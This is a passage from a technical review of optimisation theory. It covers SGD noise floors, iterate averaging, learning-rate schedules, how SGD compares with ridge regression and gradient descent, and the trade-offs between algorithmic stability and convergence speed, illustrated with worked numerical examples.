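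Two other results contradict the idea that the weights vary more in flatter directions. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, by Kühn and Rosenow (2023), points out that if every epoch uses each example exactly once, the noise within an epoch adds up to roughly zero, so later batches partly undo the effect of earlier ones. In directions below a certain curvature, this makes the variance proportional to the curvature. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) reports that the weights of trained networks varied less in flatter directions, for several batch sizes and learning rates.

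### Is parameter variance a measure of test error?

Even if the variance formula were right in every direction, it would not determine which network generalises better. With fixed basis functions and independent coefficients, the "network" is least-squares regression on $K$ features. Because the number of examples is infinite, the training loss $f$ is also the test loss. Variance in a direction adds to this loss in proportion to the eigenvalue $\lambda$, so a variance of $1/(\beta\lambda)$ adds $1/\beta$. The average test loss in the steady state is therefore $\sigma^2 + K/\beta$ for every positive $A$. Making $A$ nearly singular greatly increases the spread of the parameters but leaves the test loss unchanged.

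The same conclusion holds for finite data. In the earlier two-input problem, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, shrinking the slow feature by another factor of ten reduces its eigenvalue to 0.0001. The model can still express the same functions.

| | Small eigenvalue 0.01 | Small eigenvalue 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, $1/(\beta\det A)$ | $100/\beta$ | $10{,}000/\beta$ |
| Steps to halve the distance in the slow direction | 69 | 6,931 |
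| Excess risk at convergence | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Excess risk at step 459, signal in the fast direction | 0.0198 | 0.0100 |
| Excess risk at step 459, signal in the slow direction | 0.0199 | 0.92 |

The proxy rises a hundredfold and training slows down a hundredfold, but the risk at convergence stays the same. If training stops after 459 steps, the same change halves the risk when the signal lies in the fast direction and multiplies it by 46 when the signal lies in the slow one. The proxy is the same in both cases because $A$ is computed from the inputs alone, without the target.

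### What survives

Near-redundant parameters slow convergence if convergence means that the parameters approach their best values. Suppose two features each have a mean square of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and only the first matters, so the best coefficients are (1, 0). The eigenvalues of $A$ are 1.99, for changing both coefficients together, and 0.01, for raising one while lowering the other. If training starts from zero, the coefficients after three units of time are about (0.51, 0.48). Their distance from the best values has fallen by about 30%, and halving what remains takes about another 70 units.

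The loss, however, has already fallen 99.5% of the way to its minimum, because the features are so similar that dividing the weight between them gives almost the same predictions as putting it all on the first. The slowness is therefore mostly invisible in the loss. It comes from how the model is written down, and replacing the two features with their suitably scaled sum and difference would remove it without changing which functions the model can express.

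### Other general claims

At the end of *Theory of Deep Learning IIb*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018), including Tomaso Poggio, write that they expect fast convergence to go with good generalisation rather than trade off against it. They model SGD as a random walk that spends more time where the loss is lower. Of two minima of equal depth, the walk favours the one with more volume around it, and in high dimensions this preference is overwhelming. A flat region twice as wide in every direction has 32 times the volume in five dimensions and about $10^{30}$ times in a hundred. They argue that convergence depends on the relative size of the basins around the minima, so a network whose good minima have large basins should reach them quickly.

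Both papers associate flatness with good generalisation, yet they predict opposite effects on speed because they consider different parts of the run. A large, flat basin is easy to find, but the small gradients inside it slow the last part of the descent. A network could therefore reach a moderate training loss in few steps and still have a slow final rate of decay. The memo's experiments don't test its expectation either, since they compare the flatness of minima for real and random labels but not training speeds. Its argument about volume also assumes isotropic noise, which Chaudhari and Soatto found does not hold. *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers* (2021), a later summary of the group's theory, uses the size of the weights as its criterion rather than speed. Among solutions that fit the data, those of smallest norm have the best bound on expected error,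 and starting from small weights or using weight decay favours them.

*Neurons learn slower than they think* (Kulikovskikh, 2021) defines a "differential capability", which compares how fast test accuracy rises with how fast a classifier approaches its decision boundary. In its analysis, a higher convergence rate makes capability grow more slowly, which resembles the trade-off. But a lower rate makes capability both grow and decay faster, and changing the rate in either direction reduces differential capability. The result is about the pace of improvement during a run, so it doesn't imply that a run that converges more slowly ends with a lower test error.

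*From Optimization Dynamics to Generalization Bounds via Łojasiewicz Gradient Inequality* (2022) derives a convergence rate and a generalisation bound from a single condition, which requires the gradient to stay large as long as the loss is large. In the simplest version, the size of the gradient is at least $c\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the loss above its minimum. The loss then falls at least as fast as $e^{-c^2t}$, and the path of the weights is no longer than $2\sqrt{L_0}/c$, where $L_0$ is the starting loss. A larger $c$ improves both limits. The generalisation bound depends on the path length, so it favours fast training, as the bounds of Hardt and colleagues do. But the convergence rate and the generalisation bound are both upper limits, so a network with a weaker guarantee can still have the lower test error.

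## What does SGD's noise do in least squares?

When SGD trains a linear model on fresh examples with a constant learning rate, lowering the rate slows training but reduces the final test error. This trade-off is narrower than Dutta and Rakshit's, which does not hold in general. Noise in the gradients causes the narrower trade-off, as a short calculation shows.

### The noise floor

Suppose again that $y = x\cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. One-pass SGD with a batch size of one makes the update

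$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \eta\,(y_t - x_t\cdot w_{t-1})\,x_t.$$

In this section, $H$ is the second-moment matrix of the whole distribution of inputs, and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. Along direction $i$, a step shrinks the average distance to $w^*$ by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda_i$, and the output noise adds a random push with variance $\eta^2\sigma^2\lambda_i$. The variance $v_i$ of the weights settles where the two effects balance:

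$$v_i = (1-\eta\lambda_i)^2 v_i + \eta^2\sigma^2\lambda_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_i = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2-\eta\lambda_i} \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Direction $i$ adds $\lambda_i v_i$ to the excess risk, so the total stops falling at a noise floor of about $\eta\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/2$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues.

With eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and $\sigma^2 = 1$, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a floor of about 0.05. In the slow direction, where $\lambda = 0.01$, the distance to the minimum shrinks to 37% of its previous value every $1/(\eta\lambda) = 1{,}000$ steps. A rate of 0.01 lowers the floor to about 0.005 but raises this time to 10,000 steps. The calculation ignores the randomness of the inputs, which raises the floors slightly, to 0.059 and 0.0051 for Gaussian inputs.

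The better learning rate depends on how long training lasts and where the signal lies. Model B from the earlier two-input problem has all its signal in the slow direction. It reaches an excess risk of 0.1 after about 1,600 steps at the higher rate and about 11,800 at the lower one. Only the lower rate reaches 0.01, after about 27,000 steps. Model A has its signal in the fast direction, where the time constant is only 10 steps at the higher rate and 100 at the lower one, so reaching a low risk floor takes far less extra training.

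The floor is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so without output noise it disappears, and raising the learning rate does no harm until training becomes unstable. SGD becomes unstable at a lower rate than GD. Défossez and Bach (2014), in *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square*, show that the largest stable rate for SGD is at most $2/\mathrm{tr}(H)$, whereas GD's limit is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $H$. With 100 directions whose eigenvalues are all 1, SGD's limit is at most 0.02 and GD's is 2.

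### Averaging the iterates

In the example, the fast direction accounts for about 99% of the floor, while the slow direction determines how long training takes. Averaging the weights over thousands of steps can therefore reduce the noise without slowing learning, because the noise in the fast direction changes within tens of steps and mostly cancels in the average.

Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, point out that each step multiplies the expected difference between the weights and $w^*$ by $I-\eta H$, so the long-run mean of the weights is exactly $w^*$. They proved that with a constant learning rate the excess risk of the averaged weights falls like $1/n$ after $n$ steps, however small the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is. No algorithm can achieve a better dependence on $n$. For losses other than squared error,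 *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (2017) shows that the long-run mean differs from the optimum by an amount of order $\eta$, so averaging lowers the excess-risk floor but doesn't remove it.

For an average of all the iterates in $d$ dimensions, Défossez and Bach split the excess risk into two parts when $n$ is large and $\eta$ is small:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{\eta^2 n^2}\sum_i \frac{(w_i^*)^2}{\lambda_i}}_{\text{bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

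The bias comes from starting at zero instead of at $w^*$, and the variance comes from the output noise. The learning rate appears only in the bias, so lowering it makes the result worse. The bias can exceed the variance for a long time. For model B at $\eta = 0.1$, the bias is $10^6/n^2$ and the variance is $2/n$, so the bias is larger until step 500,000.

Much of this bias comes from the early iterates, so a common remedy is tail averaging, which leaves the first part of the run out of the average. The table gives approximate excess risks for model B with Gaussian inputs.

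| | $\eta=0.1$, 10,000 steps | $\eta=0.01$, 10,000 steps | $\eta=0.1$, 100,000 steps | $\eta=0.01$, 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | 0.059 | 0.14 | 0.059 | 0.0051 |
| Average of all iterates | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| Average of the last half | 0.0004 | 0.23 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

If we keep only the last iterate, the lower learning rate does better than the higher one by a factor of more than ten on the longer run. With either kind of averaging, the higher rate does at least as well at both run lengths.

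### Lowering the learning rate

Another remedy is to start with a high learning rate and lower it later. Suppose model B trains at 0.1 for 5,000 steps, which is enough to learn almost all of the signal, and then at 0.01 for 500 steps. The fast direction settles at its new, lower noise level within a few hundred steps. After 5,500 steps in total, the excess risk is about 0.0056, which a constant rate of 0.01 takes about 38,000 steps to reach.

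Ge and colleagues (2019), in *The Step Decay Schedule*, studied geometric decay, which cuts the learning rate by a constant factor at regular intervals. They proved that with this schedule the last iterate comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible worst-case rate. Schedules in which the learning rate falls as a power of the step number do clearly worse. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize*, extended the analysis to models with more parameters than examples and found that geometric decay has the same advantage on individual problems, not only in the worst case.

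### One pass over many directions

With two directions, the variance after averaging can't exceed about $2\sigma^2/n$. A model with more directions than examples could in principle have a much larger variance, and the learning rate matters again. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, derived bounds for this case. Let $k$ be the number of eigenvalues that are at least $1/(\eta n)$, which are the directions that SGD has time to learn in $n$ steps. When SGD starts from zero and averages all its iterates, the excess risk is, up to constants,

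$$\sum_{i\le k}\frac{(w_i^*)^2}{\eta^2n^2\lambda_i} + \sum_{i>k}\lambda_i (w_i^*)^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{D}{n}, \qquad D = k + (\eta n)^2\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2.$$

The first two sums are the bias, which consists of a small remainder in each learned direction and the whole signal in the others. $D$ acts as an effective dimension in which each learned direction counts as 1 and each slower one counts as $(\eta n\lambda_i)^2$, which is less than 1. Gradients differ between examples even without output noise, and this adds a further term. It acts like a small increase in $\sigma^2$ that depends on how much signal SGD still has to learn. Zou and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form, so the formula describes the actual risk, at least for Gaussian inputs and a correctly specified model.

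Suppose the eigenvalues are $1/i^2$, there are 10,000 examples, $\sigma^2 = 1$, and the target has a weight of 1 in the fastest direction and nothing elsewhere. Ignoring constants, the formula gives:

| Learning rate | Effective dimension | Variance | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42 | 0.0042 | 0.000001 | 0.0042 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |
| 0.001 | 3.7 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.0104 |

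Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 slows training but improves the result, while lowering it further makes the result worse. Averaging also makes the variance less sensitive to the learning rate. A hundredfold cut in the rate reduces the variance about elevenfold, whereas it would reduce the last iterate's floor a hundredfold.

If the distance between the start and $w^*$ is bounded, the bound gives an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ for eigenvalues $1/i^2$ and of order $(\log n)/n$ for eigenvalues $e^{-i}$. Zou and colleagues point out that, when there are more parameters than examples and the eigenvalues decay like $i^{-a}$ with $a$ above 1, the excess risk of averaged SGD vanishes as $n$ grows, but that of the smallest-norm solution, which GD converges to from zero, doesn't.

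The 2021 upper and lower bounds for tail averaging didn't match, and Zhao, Li and Gu (2026), in *Settling the Burn-in Gap*, found that both were loose. The steps discarded before averaging, called the burn-in, shrink the initial error in fast directions exponentially, which the upper bound didn't include. But early in the run, while that error is still large, random differences between examples move some of it into slow directions, where it survives the burn-in. The lower bound didn't include this effect.

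Zhao and colleagues show that burn-in removes the starting error less completely than the average path suggests. Their example has two Gaussian inputs, no output noise and an initial error only in the fast direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, a burn-in of 1,000 steps and an average over the next 1,000, the earlier lower bound allows an excess risk of about $10^{-95}$, while the true value is at least of order $10^{-5}$, ignoring constants. The new upper and lower bounds agree up to constants under a condition on the learning rate. If the eigenvalues decay like a power law, a single rate satisfies this condition for runs of any length.

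### SGD and ridge regression

One-pass SGD takes as many steps as it has examples, so its speed limits how much it can learn from a data set. Ridge regression has no such limit because it solves its penalised problem exactly. In *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked how many examples SGD needs to match ridge's excess risk when both methods are tuned. They considered only cases in which ridge does reasonably well, with an excess risk below $\sigma^2$.

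For Gaussian inputs, tail-averaged SGD matches ridge on $n$ examples, up to a constant factor, if it has at least

$$(1+R^2)\;\kappa(n)\;\log(a)\; n, \qquad \kappa(n) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{n\,\lambda_{\min(n,d)}},$$

examples. Here $R^2$ is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance, and $a$ grows with $\kappa(n)$, $R$ and the sample size. The factor $\kappa(n)$ measures how steeply the eigenvalues fall. It is 1 if $n$ equal eigenvalues make up the whole spectrum, and it is large if some directions are much slower than the average.

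If the eigenvalues fall as $1/i$ or more slowly, $R^2$ is constant and there are about as many dimensions as examples, the requirement becomes $n\log^2 n$. At $n = 10{,}000$ that is about 85 times as much data, though Zou and colleagues describe the increase as only logarithmic. The condition is sufficient but may be pessimistic. In Zou and colleagues' simulations with 200 dimensions, SGD needed more examples than ridge only by a nearly constant factor, even on the target that was worst for SGD. If the target has no preferred direction, SGD provably needs no more examples than ridge.

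SGD can also win by a wide margin. In one family of problems, all of the signal lies in the fastest direction and there is a long, flat tail of weaker ones. Ridge again has to shrink the signal to suppress the noise in the tail. If $\tilde\lambda$ is the effective penalty, its excess risk is of order

$$\frac{\tilde\lambda^2}{n^2} + \frac{n}{\tilde\lambda^2},$$

which is at least of order $1/\sqrt n$ for every choice of penalty. SGD with a learning rate of order $(\log n)/n$ learns the signal exponentially fast while learning little in the tail, and its excess risk is of order $(\log^2 n)/n$. With a million examples and constants ignored, these are 0.001 and 0.0002. Ridge needs almost quadratically more data to match SGD.

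Ridge does better than SGD when the signal lies in a very slow direction. Suppose there are two directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.00001, and the signal is in the slow one. With 1,000 examples, ridge with no penalty achieves an excess risk of order $\sigma^2/1{,}000$, while SGD needs at least about 100,000 examples to learn the signal at all. Ridge also does better if there is no noise and the examples span the whole space, because it can recover $w^*$ exactly and SGD cannot in a finite number of steps. So SGD's regularisation helps on problems SGD can learn quickly.

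### SGD and full-batch gradient descent

GD can take any number of steps on the same examples, so it doesn't share SGD's difficulty with slow directions. For this reason, *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu et al., Conference on Learning Theory, 2026) can guarantee that GD's risk is within a constant factor of ridge's on the same number of examples, although the constant depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. GD does better than one-pass SGD on some problems and worse on others.

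The reason is that the two methods have different lower limits on their regularisation. One-pass SGD behaves as if it had a ridge penalty of about $1/(\eta n)$, ignoring a logarithm. Since a stable $\eta$ is at most of order $1/\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the penalty can't fall much below $1/n$ for inputs of ordinary size. For GD, the corresponding penalty is

$$\frac{1}{\eta t} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i,$$

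where $t$ is the number of steps and the sum runs over the weak directions. Longer training removes the first term but not the second.

GD is therefore never worse than SGD, up to a constant, when the eigenvalues of the weak directions have a small enough sum. Wu and colleagues require that for every threshold $\theta$, the eigenvalues below $\theta$ sum to at most a constant times $\theta$ times the number of eigenvalues at or above it. For eigenvalues $1/i^2$ and $\theta = 0.01$, ten eigenvalues are at or above the threshold and the rest sum to 0.095, just under $10\times 0.01$. Exponential decay and any power law $i^{-a}$ with $a$ above 1 satisfy the condition. Eigenvalues that decay like $1/(i\log^a i)$ violate it, and so does the earlier problem with one strong direction and at least $n^2$ tiny ones. With 100 examples, that problem's tiny eigenvalues sum to 1, about 63 times the strong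 eigenvalue of 0.016.

Under a power law with exponent $a$, GD can have much lower excess risk than one-pass SGD. Let $r$ again measure how strongly the target concentrates in fast directions. One-pass SGD reaches the best possible rate, up to logarithms, only if $r$ is at least $(a-1)/(2a)$, which is one third for $a = 3$. If $a = 3$ and $r = 0.1$, the excess risk falls like $n^{-0.375}$ for GD and $n^{-0.2}$ for SGD. Ignoring constants, these rates give excess risks of 0.03 and 0.16 at 10,000 examples.

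The evidence that SGD can beat GD is much weaker in practice, because the rates in the problem with one strong direction apply only to enormous data sets. Its strong eigenvalue is $n^{-0.9}$, which is 0.00025 for 10,000 examples. With the theorem's decaying learning rate, SGD covers only about 13% of the distance to the true weight in one pass, so the excess risk starts at 1 and is still at least 0.75. GD run to convergence reduces it to about 0.08. By the same calculation, SGD overtakes GD only at around $10^{30}$ examples. The theorem proves that neither method is better on every problem, but it gives no reason to expect SGD to do better at realistic sizes.

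Wu and colleagues also consider SGD that reuses its examples. If each epoch uses every example exactly once, SGD can match one-pass SGD by stopping after one epoch, or approximate GD by training for many epochs with a tiny learning rate. With the best settings, it is therefore at least as good as both. This argument fails if SGD draws its examples at random with replacement.

### Exact risk curves for repeated passes

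Sampling with replacement from a fixed training set is the setting of Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*. They derived the full curves of training and test loss for large least-squares problems. If $L(t)$ and $R(t)$ are the training and test losses of GD with infinitesimal steps, SGD's losses $\Psi$ and $\Omega$ satisfy

$$\Psi(t) = L(t) + \int_0^t K_L(t,s)\,\Psi(s)\,ds, \qquad \Omega(t) = R(t) + \int_0^t K_R(t,s)\,\Psi(s)\,ds.$$

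At each time $s$, SGD adds noise in proportion to its current training loss. The functions $K_L$ and $K_R$ give the share of that noise that still affects the training and test losses at a later time $t$, and they are never negative. SGD's test loss is therefore never below GD's at the same point in training, and if GD overfits, SGD does too.

This is because the average path of SGD is the path of GD and the test loss is convex, so random deviations from that path raise the loss on average. This holds even if the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, so the noise doesn't protect against a shift in the data either. One-pass SGD can still beat GD on the same number of examples, because it follows, on average, the path of GD on the true distribution, not on the training set.

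The harm from the noise depends on the final training loss. With a constant learning rate and no ridge penalty, the extra test error settles at roughly the noise floor from the start of this section, but with the remaining mean squared training error in place of $\sigma^2$. It vanishes if the model fits every training example exactly, because the gradients are then all zero at the solution, so there is no trade-off between a high learning rate and a low noise floor. It also vanishes if the learning rate shrinks to zero slowly enough for training to finish. Even when the training error stays above zero, the extra test error can be tiny. In a simulation by Ali and colleagues, SGD stopped at its best point had 1.0032 times the risk of the best ridge solution and took less time to compute.

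### When SGD converges faster

According to Paquette and colleagues, SGD's benefit in least squares is its speed. They compare it with momentum GD, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one and is much faster than plain GD when the eigenvalues differ widely.

Let $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of the sum $\sum_j x_jx_j^\top$ over the $n$ training examples. Without a ridge penalty, two condition numbers determine the speeds:

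$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}, \qquad \bar\kappa = \frac{\frac1n\sum_i\lambda_i}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

The number of epochs needed grows in proportion to $\kappa$ for plain GD, to $\sqrt\kappa$ for GD with well-tuned momentum, and to $\bar\kappa$ for SGD. Paquette and colleagues define the implicit-conditioning ratio as $\bar\kappa/\sqrt\kappa$. This is about the number of epochs SGD needs divided by the number GD with momentum needs, so SGD is faster when the ratio is below 1.

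Suppose there are 100,000 examples whose inputs have length 1, so the eigenvalues sum to 100,000, and the smallest is 0.01. Then $\bar\kappa$ is 100. If the largest eigenvalue is 2,500, $\sqrt\kappa$ is 500 and the ratio is 0.2, so SGD needs a fifth as many epochs as momentum. If the largest is 4, $\sqrt\kappa$ is 20 and the ratio is 5, so momentum is five times faster. Momentum therefore does better when the eigenvalues are similar in size. A few very large eigenvalues favour SGD because they force GD to use a small learning rate. SGD's learning-rate limit depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues, and SGD takes 100,000 steps per epoch.

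Paquette and colleagues found that standard image sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 tend to have ratios below 1, while uncorrelated Gaussian inputs have ratios above 1. In their simulations, SGD was ahead early on even where momentum was faster overall, because momentum tuned for a long run starts badly. They also trained a two-layer network on 500 images of cars and planes, varying its ratio by changing the activation function. The ratio at the start of training correctly predicted which method would be faster. This test was very small, and the theory covers only convex quadratic losses.

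The difference in speed can look like a difference in generalisation. If a researcher trains the same model with SGD and with full-batch GD for 30 epochs each, SGD may have the lower test error only because it has learned more of the signal. Paquette and colleagues warn that any experiment with a limited computing budget has this problem.

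## Must a faster algorithm be less stable?

Exact formulas for test error exist for least squares but not for most other losses. For convex losses in general, theorists often rely on algorithmic stability, which measures how little an algorithm's output changes when one training example changes. The stability bounds of Hardt and colleagues are tighter for shorter training. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, prove that an algorithm with a faster worst-case convergence rate must be less stable in the worst case. These results are compatible because a faster algorithm loses stability sooner but also needs fewer steps, and the two effects can cancel.

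### Why stability limits the gap

Suppose two training sets $S$ and $S'$ of $n$ examples differ in only one example. An algorithm is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every possible example $z$, the models trained on $S$ and $S'$ have expected losses on $z$ that differ by at most $\epsilon$. The expectation is over the algorithm's randomness, such as the choice of batches.

An $\epsilon$-uniformly stable algorithm has an expected generalisation gap of at most $\epsilon$. The proof compares two models, one trained on $n$ examples and the other on the same set with example $i$ replaced by a fresh draw from the same distribution. The first model's loss on example $i$, averaged over $i$, is the training loss. The second model was not trained on example $i$, so its expected loss on that example is the expected test loss. The two training sets differ in only one example, so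 by stability the models' expected losses on example $i$ differ by at most $\epsilon$.

An algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly stable. Storing every training example in a table and guessing on all others is very unstable, because when an example is replaced in the training set, the algorithm goes from answering it correctly to guessing.

### Two runs that differ in one example

To bound the stability of SGD, Hardt and colleagues compare a run on $S$ with a run on $S'$. Both runs start from the same weights and pick examples in the same random order. Assume that each example's loss is convex, that its slope is at most $G$, and that it is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved. Two things can happen at a step with learning rate $\eta$:

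- With probability $1-1/n$, SGD picks an example that the two sets share. Both runs then take a gradient step on the same convex function. If $\eta$ is at most $2/M$, such a step never moves two points further apart.
- With probability $1/n$, SGD picks the example that differs. Each run moves by at most $\eta G$, so the distance between them grows by at most $2\eta G$.

The expected distance therefore grows by at most $2\eta G/n$ per step. The loss on any example changes by at most $G$ times the distance, so after $T$ steps

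$$\epsilon \le \frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

With $G = 1$, a learning rate of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.02 after one epoch and 0.2 after ten. Averaging the iterates halves these values. The bound depends on the sum of the learning rates, so it is the same for a run with a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many steps.

If the losses are also strongly convex, with curvature of at least $\gamma$ in every direction, each shared step brings the two runs closer together. The bound becomes $2G^2/(\gamma n)$ however long training lasts.

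Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a step on the same example can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to $1+\eta M$. Hardt and colleagues use the fact that the runs stay identical until SGD meets the differing example, which happens in the first $m$ steps with probability at most $m/n$. If the learning rate at step $t$ is at most $c/t$, it will usually be small by the time the runs separate, and the bound grows like $T^{1-1/(Mc+1)}/n$. For ten epochs over 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, this is 0.03 if $Mc = 1$ but 3.2 if $Mc = 9$, which is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. Practitioners also usually lower the learning rate more slowly than $c/t$.

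"Train faster, generalize better" therefore guarantees a low test loss only when SGD reaches a low training loss in few steps. The same bound implies that, in convex problems, SGD can fit random labels only slowly. No model can do better than chance on new examples with random labels, so fitting them opens a large gap between training and test loss, say 0.5. With $G = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the learning rates must sum to at least 2,500 to produce that gap, which takes 25,000 steps at a rate of 0.1.

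But a long run can also have a small gap, because the bound is only an upper limit. The model that trains faster doesn't always have the smaller bound either, since $G$ can differ between models. Suppose two convex models each train on a million examples at a rate of 0.01. One needs 1,000 steps and has $G = 10$, so its bound is 0.002. The other needs 10,000 steps but has $G = 1$, so its bound is 0.0002, ten times smaller. The bounds therefore don't support the advice to choose architectures that SGD trains quickly.

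### A limit on speed and stability together

Let $w^*$ be the weights with the lowest test loss and $\hat w$ the weights that an algorithm has reached after $T$ steps. The excess risk of $\hat w$ is a sum of three differences:

$$\underbrace{R(\hat w) - R_n(\hat w)}_{\text{generalisation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{R_n(\hat w) - R_n(w^*)}_{\text{training loss relative to } w^*} \;+\; \underbrace{R_n(w^*) - R(w^*)}_{\text{zero on average}},$$

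where $R$ is the test loss and $R_n$ the training loss. The last difference averages to zero because $w^*$ doesn't depend on the training set. The middle one is at most the optimisation error, which is the height of the training loss above its minimum, because $w^*$ can't have a training loss below that minimum. The expected gap is at most the stability $\epsilon$. So the expected excess risk is at most stability plus expected optimisation error.

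This holds for every loss and every data distribution. Chen and colleagues then consider the worst case over all smooth convex losses on a bounded domain. From $n$ examples, no method can guarantee an excess risk below a level known as the minimax risk, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$ for this class. An algorithm's worst-case instability and worst-case optimisation error must therefore add up to at least that much, at every step:

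$$\epsilon_{\text{stab}}(T,n) + \epsilon_{\text{opt}}(T,n) \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\sqrt n}.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the size of the domain and the smoothness of the losses. For strongly convex losses, the right-hand side is of order $1/n$.

The inequality also limits how fast an algorithm can converge. Suppose an algorithm's instability is at most $s(T)/n$ and its optimisation error doesn't depend on $n$. The optimisation error is then at least $c/\sqrt n - s(T)/n$ for every $n$, and choosing $\sqrt n = 2s(T)/c$ gives a lower bound of $c^2/(4s(T))$. The instability of GD grows like $T/n$, so its worst-case training loss can't approach the minimum faster than $1/T$, which is the rate it achieves.

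Nesterov's accelerated method takes each gradient at a point extrapolated from the last two iterates, and its training loss approaches the minimum like $1/T^2$. Chen and colleagues proved that its instability on quadratic losses is at most of order $T^2/n$. Without constants, the sum of instability and optimisation error for 10,000 examples is:

| Steps | GD: $T/n + 1/T$ | Nesterov: $T^2/n + 1/T^2$ |
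|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2005 | 0.0425 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.052 | 0.0425 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 1.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 100 |

After 100 steps, the accelerated method is much less stable than GD, with an instability of 1 compared with 0.01. But both methods reach the same lowest sum of optimisation error and instability, 0.02, and the accelerated method reaches it after 10 steps instead of 100. Its stopping time has to be more exact, though. GD stays within twice its lowest sum if it stops anywhere between steps 27 and 373, while the accelerated method has to stop between steps 6 and 19.

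Greater stability requires slower worst-case convergence, but slow convergence doesn't guarantee stability. SGD with a constant learning rate has the same instability bound as GD, $T/n$, yet its optimisation error stops falling at a noise floor. Momentum doesn't always speed up convergence. GD with fixed momentum (the heavy-ball method) has an instability of order $T/n$ on quadratics and a worst-case optimisation error of order $1/T$, the same as plain GD.

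### Why the theorem cannot rank two networks

The theorem of Chen and colleagues compares algorithms by their worst results over a class of problems. An algorithm may be least stable on one problem and slowest on another. Two networks trained with the same algorithm count as two problems, and the theorem gives the same inequality for both.

In the least-squares example, GD trains models A and B on smooth convex losses. Model A converges faster and generalises better, which is consistent with the theorem because neither model has to be the worst case in its class. The theorem also doesn't cover the non-convex losses of neural networks.

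Even on a single convex problem, the sum of instability and optimisation error is only an upper bound on the excess risk, so a method with a larger sum can still have lower test error.

### Acceleration beyond quadratic losses

Chen and colleagues conjectured that the $T^2/n$ bound for Nesterov's method holds for all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren (2021), in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*, disproved this by constructing a smooth convex function of one variable on which two runs from nearly identical starting points separate exponentially fast. The method's uniform stability therefore deteriorates like $e^{cT}/n$ for some constant $c$, and it gives no useful guarantee after a number of steps proportional to $\log n$.

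Quadratics are an exception. Their curvature is the same everywhere, so the difference between two runs follows a fixed linear rule and grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. On other convex functions, the curvature can change along the path. On a flat stretch, the run with more momentum pulls ahead. When the two reach a curved stretch, the run that is behind meets a steeper slope, picks up more momentum and overtakes the other by a wider margin. With a momentum of 0.9 and the greatest possible curvature at every third step, the difference can grow by a factor of at least $1.15^t$ in $t$ steps. At that rate, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 after 66 steps.

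The instability comes from Nesterov's method itself, not from its speed. *Uniform Stability for First-Order Empirical Risk Minimization* (Attia and Koren, 2022) gives a procedure that makes any fast method for smooth convex losses stable. The procedure adds a penalty on the squared distance from the starting point, runs the fast method until it is close to the minimum of the penalised loss, then halves the penalty and repeats. The penalty makes the problem strongly convex, so its minimum hardly moves when one example changes, and the fast method approaches that minimum exponentially fast. Applied to Nesterov's method, the procedure has instability of order $T^2/n$ and, up to logarithmic factors, an optimisation error of order $1/T^2$. Up to constants and logarithms, the right-hand column of the table therefore applies to all smooth convex losses when the modified method is used.

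Training usually combines momentum with random batches, and the stability results are better in that setting. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) studied SGD with a fixed momentum $m$ between 0 and 1, in both the heavy-ball and Nesterov forms. They measured stability on average over training sets, not in the worst case, and found that momentum worsens the stability bound by a factor of at most about $1/(1-m)^{3/2}$, which is about 32 for $m = 0.9$. With suitable learning rates, the excess risk is still of the best possible order, $1/\sqrt n$. Lei and colleagues explain that this is compatible with the exponential instability, which concerns full-batch gradients and the worst pair of training sets.

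Their bound on instability also contains the sum of the training losses along the run, so reducing the training loss quickly strengthens the guarantee if the learning rate stays the same.

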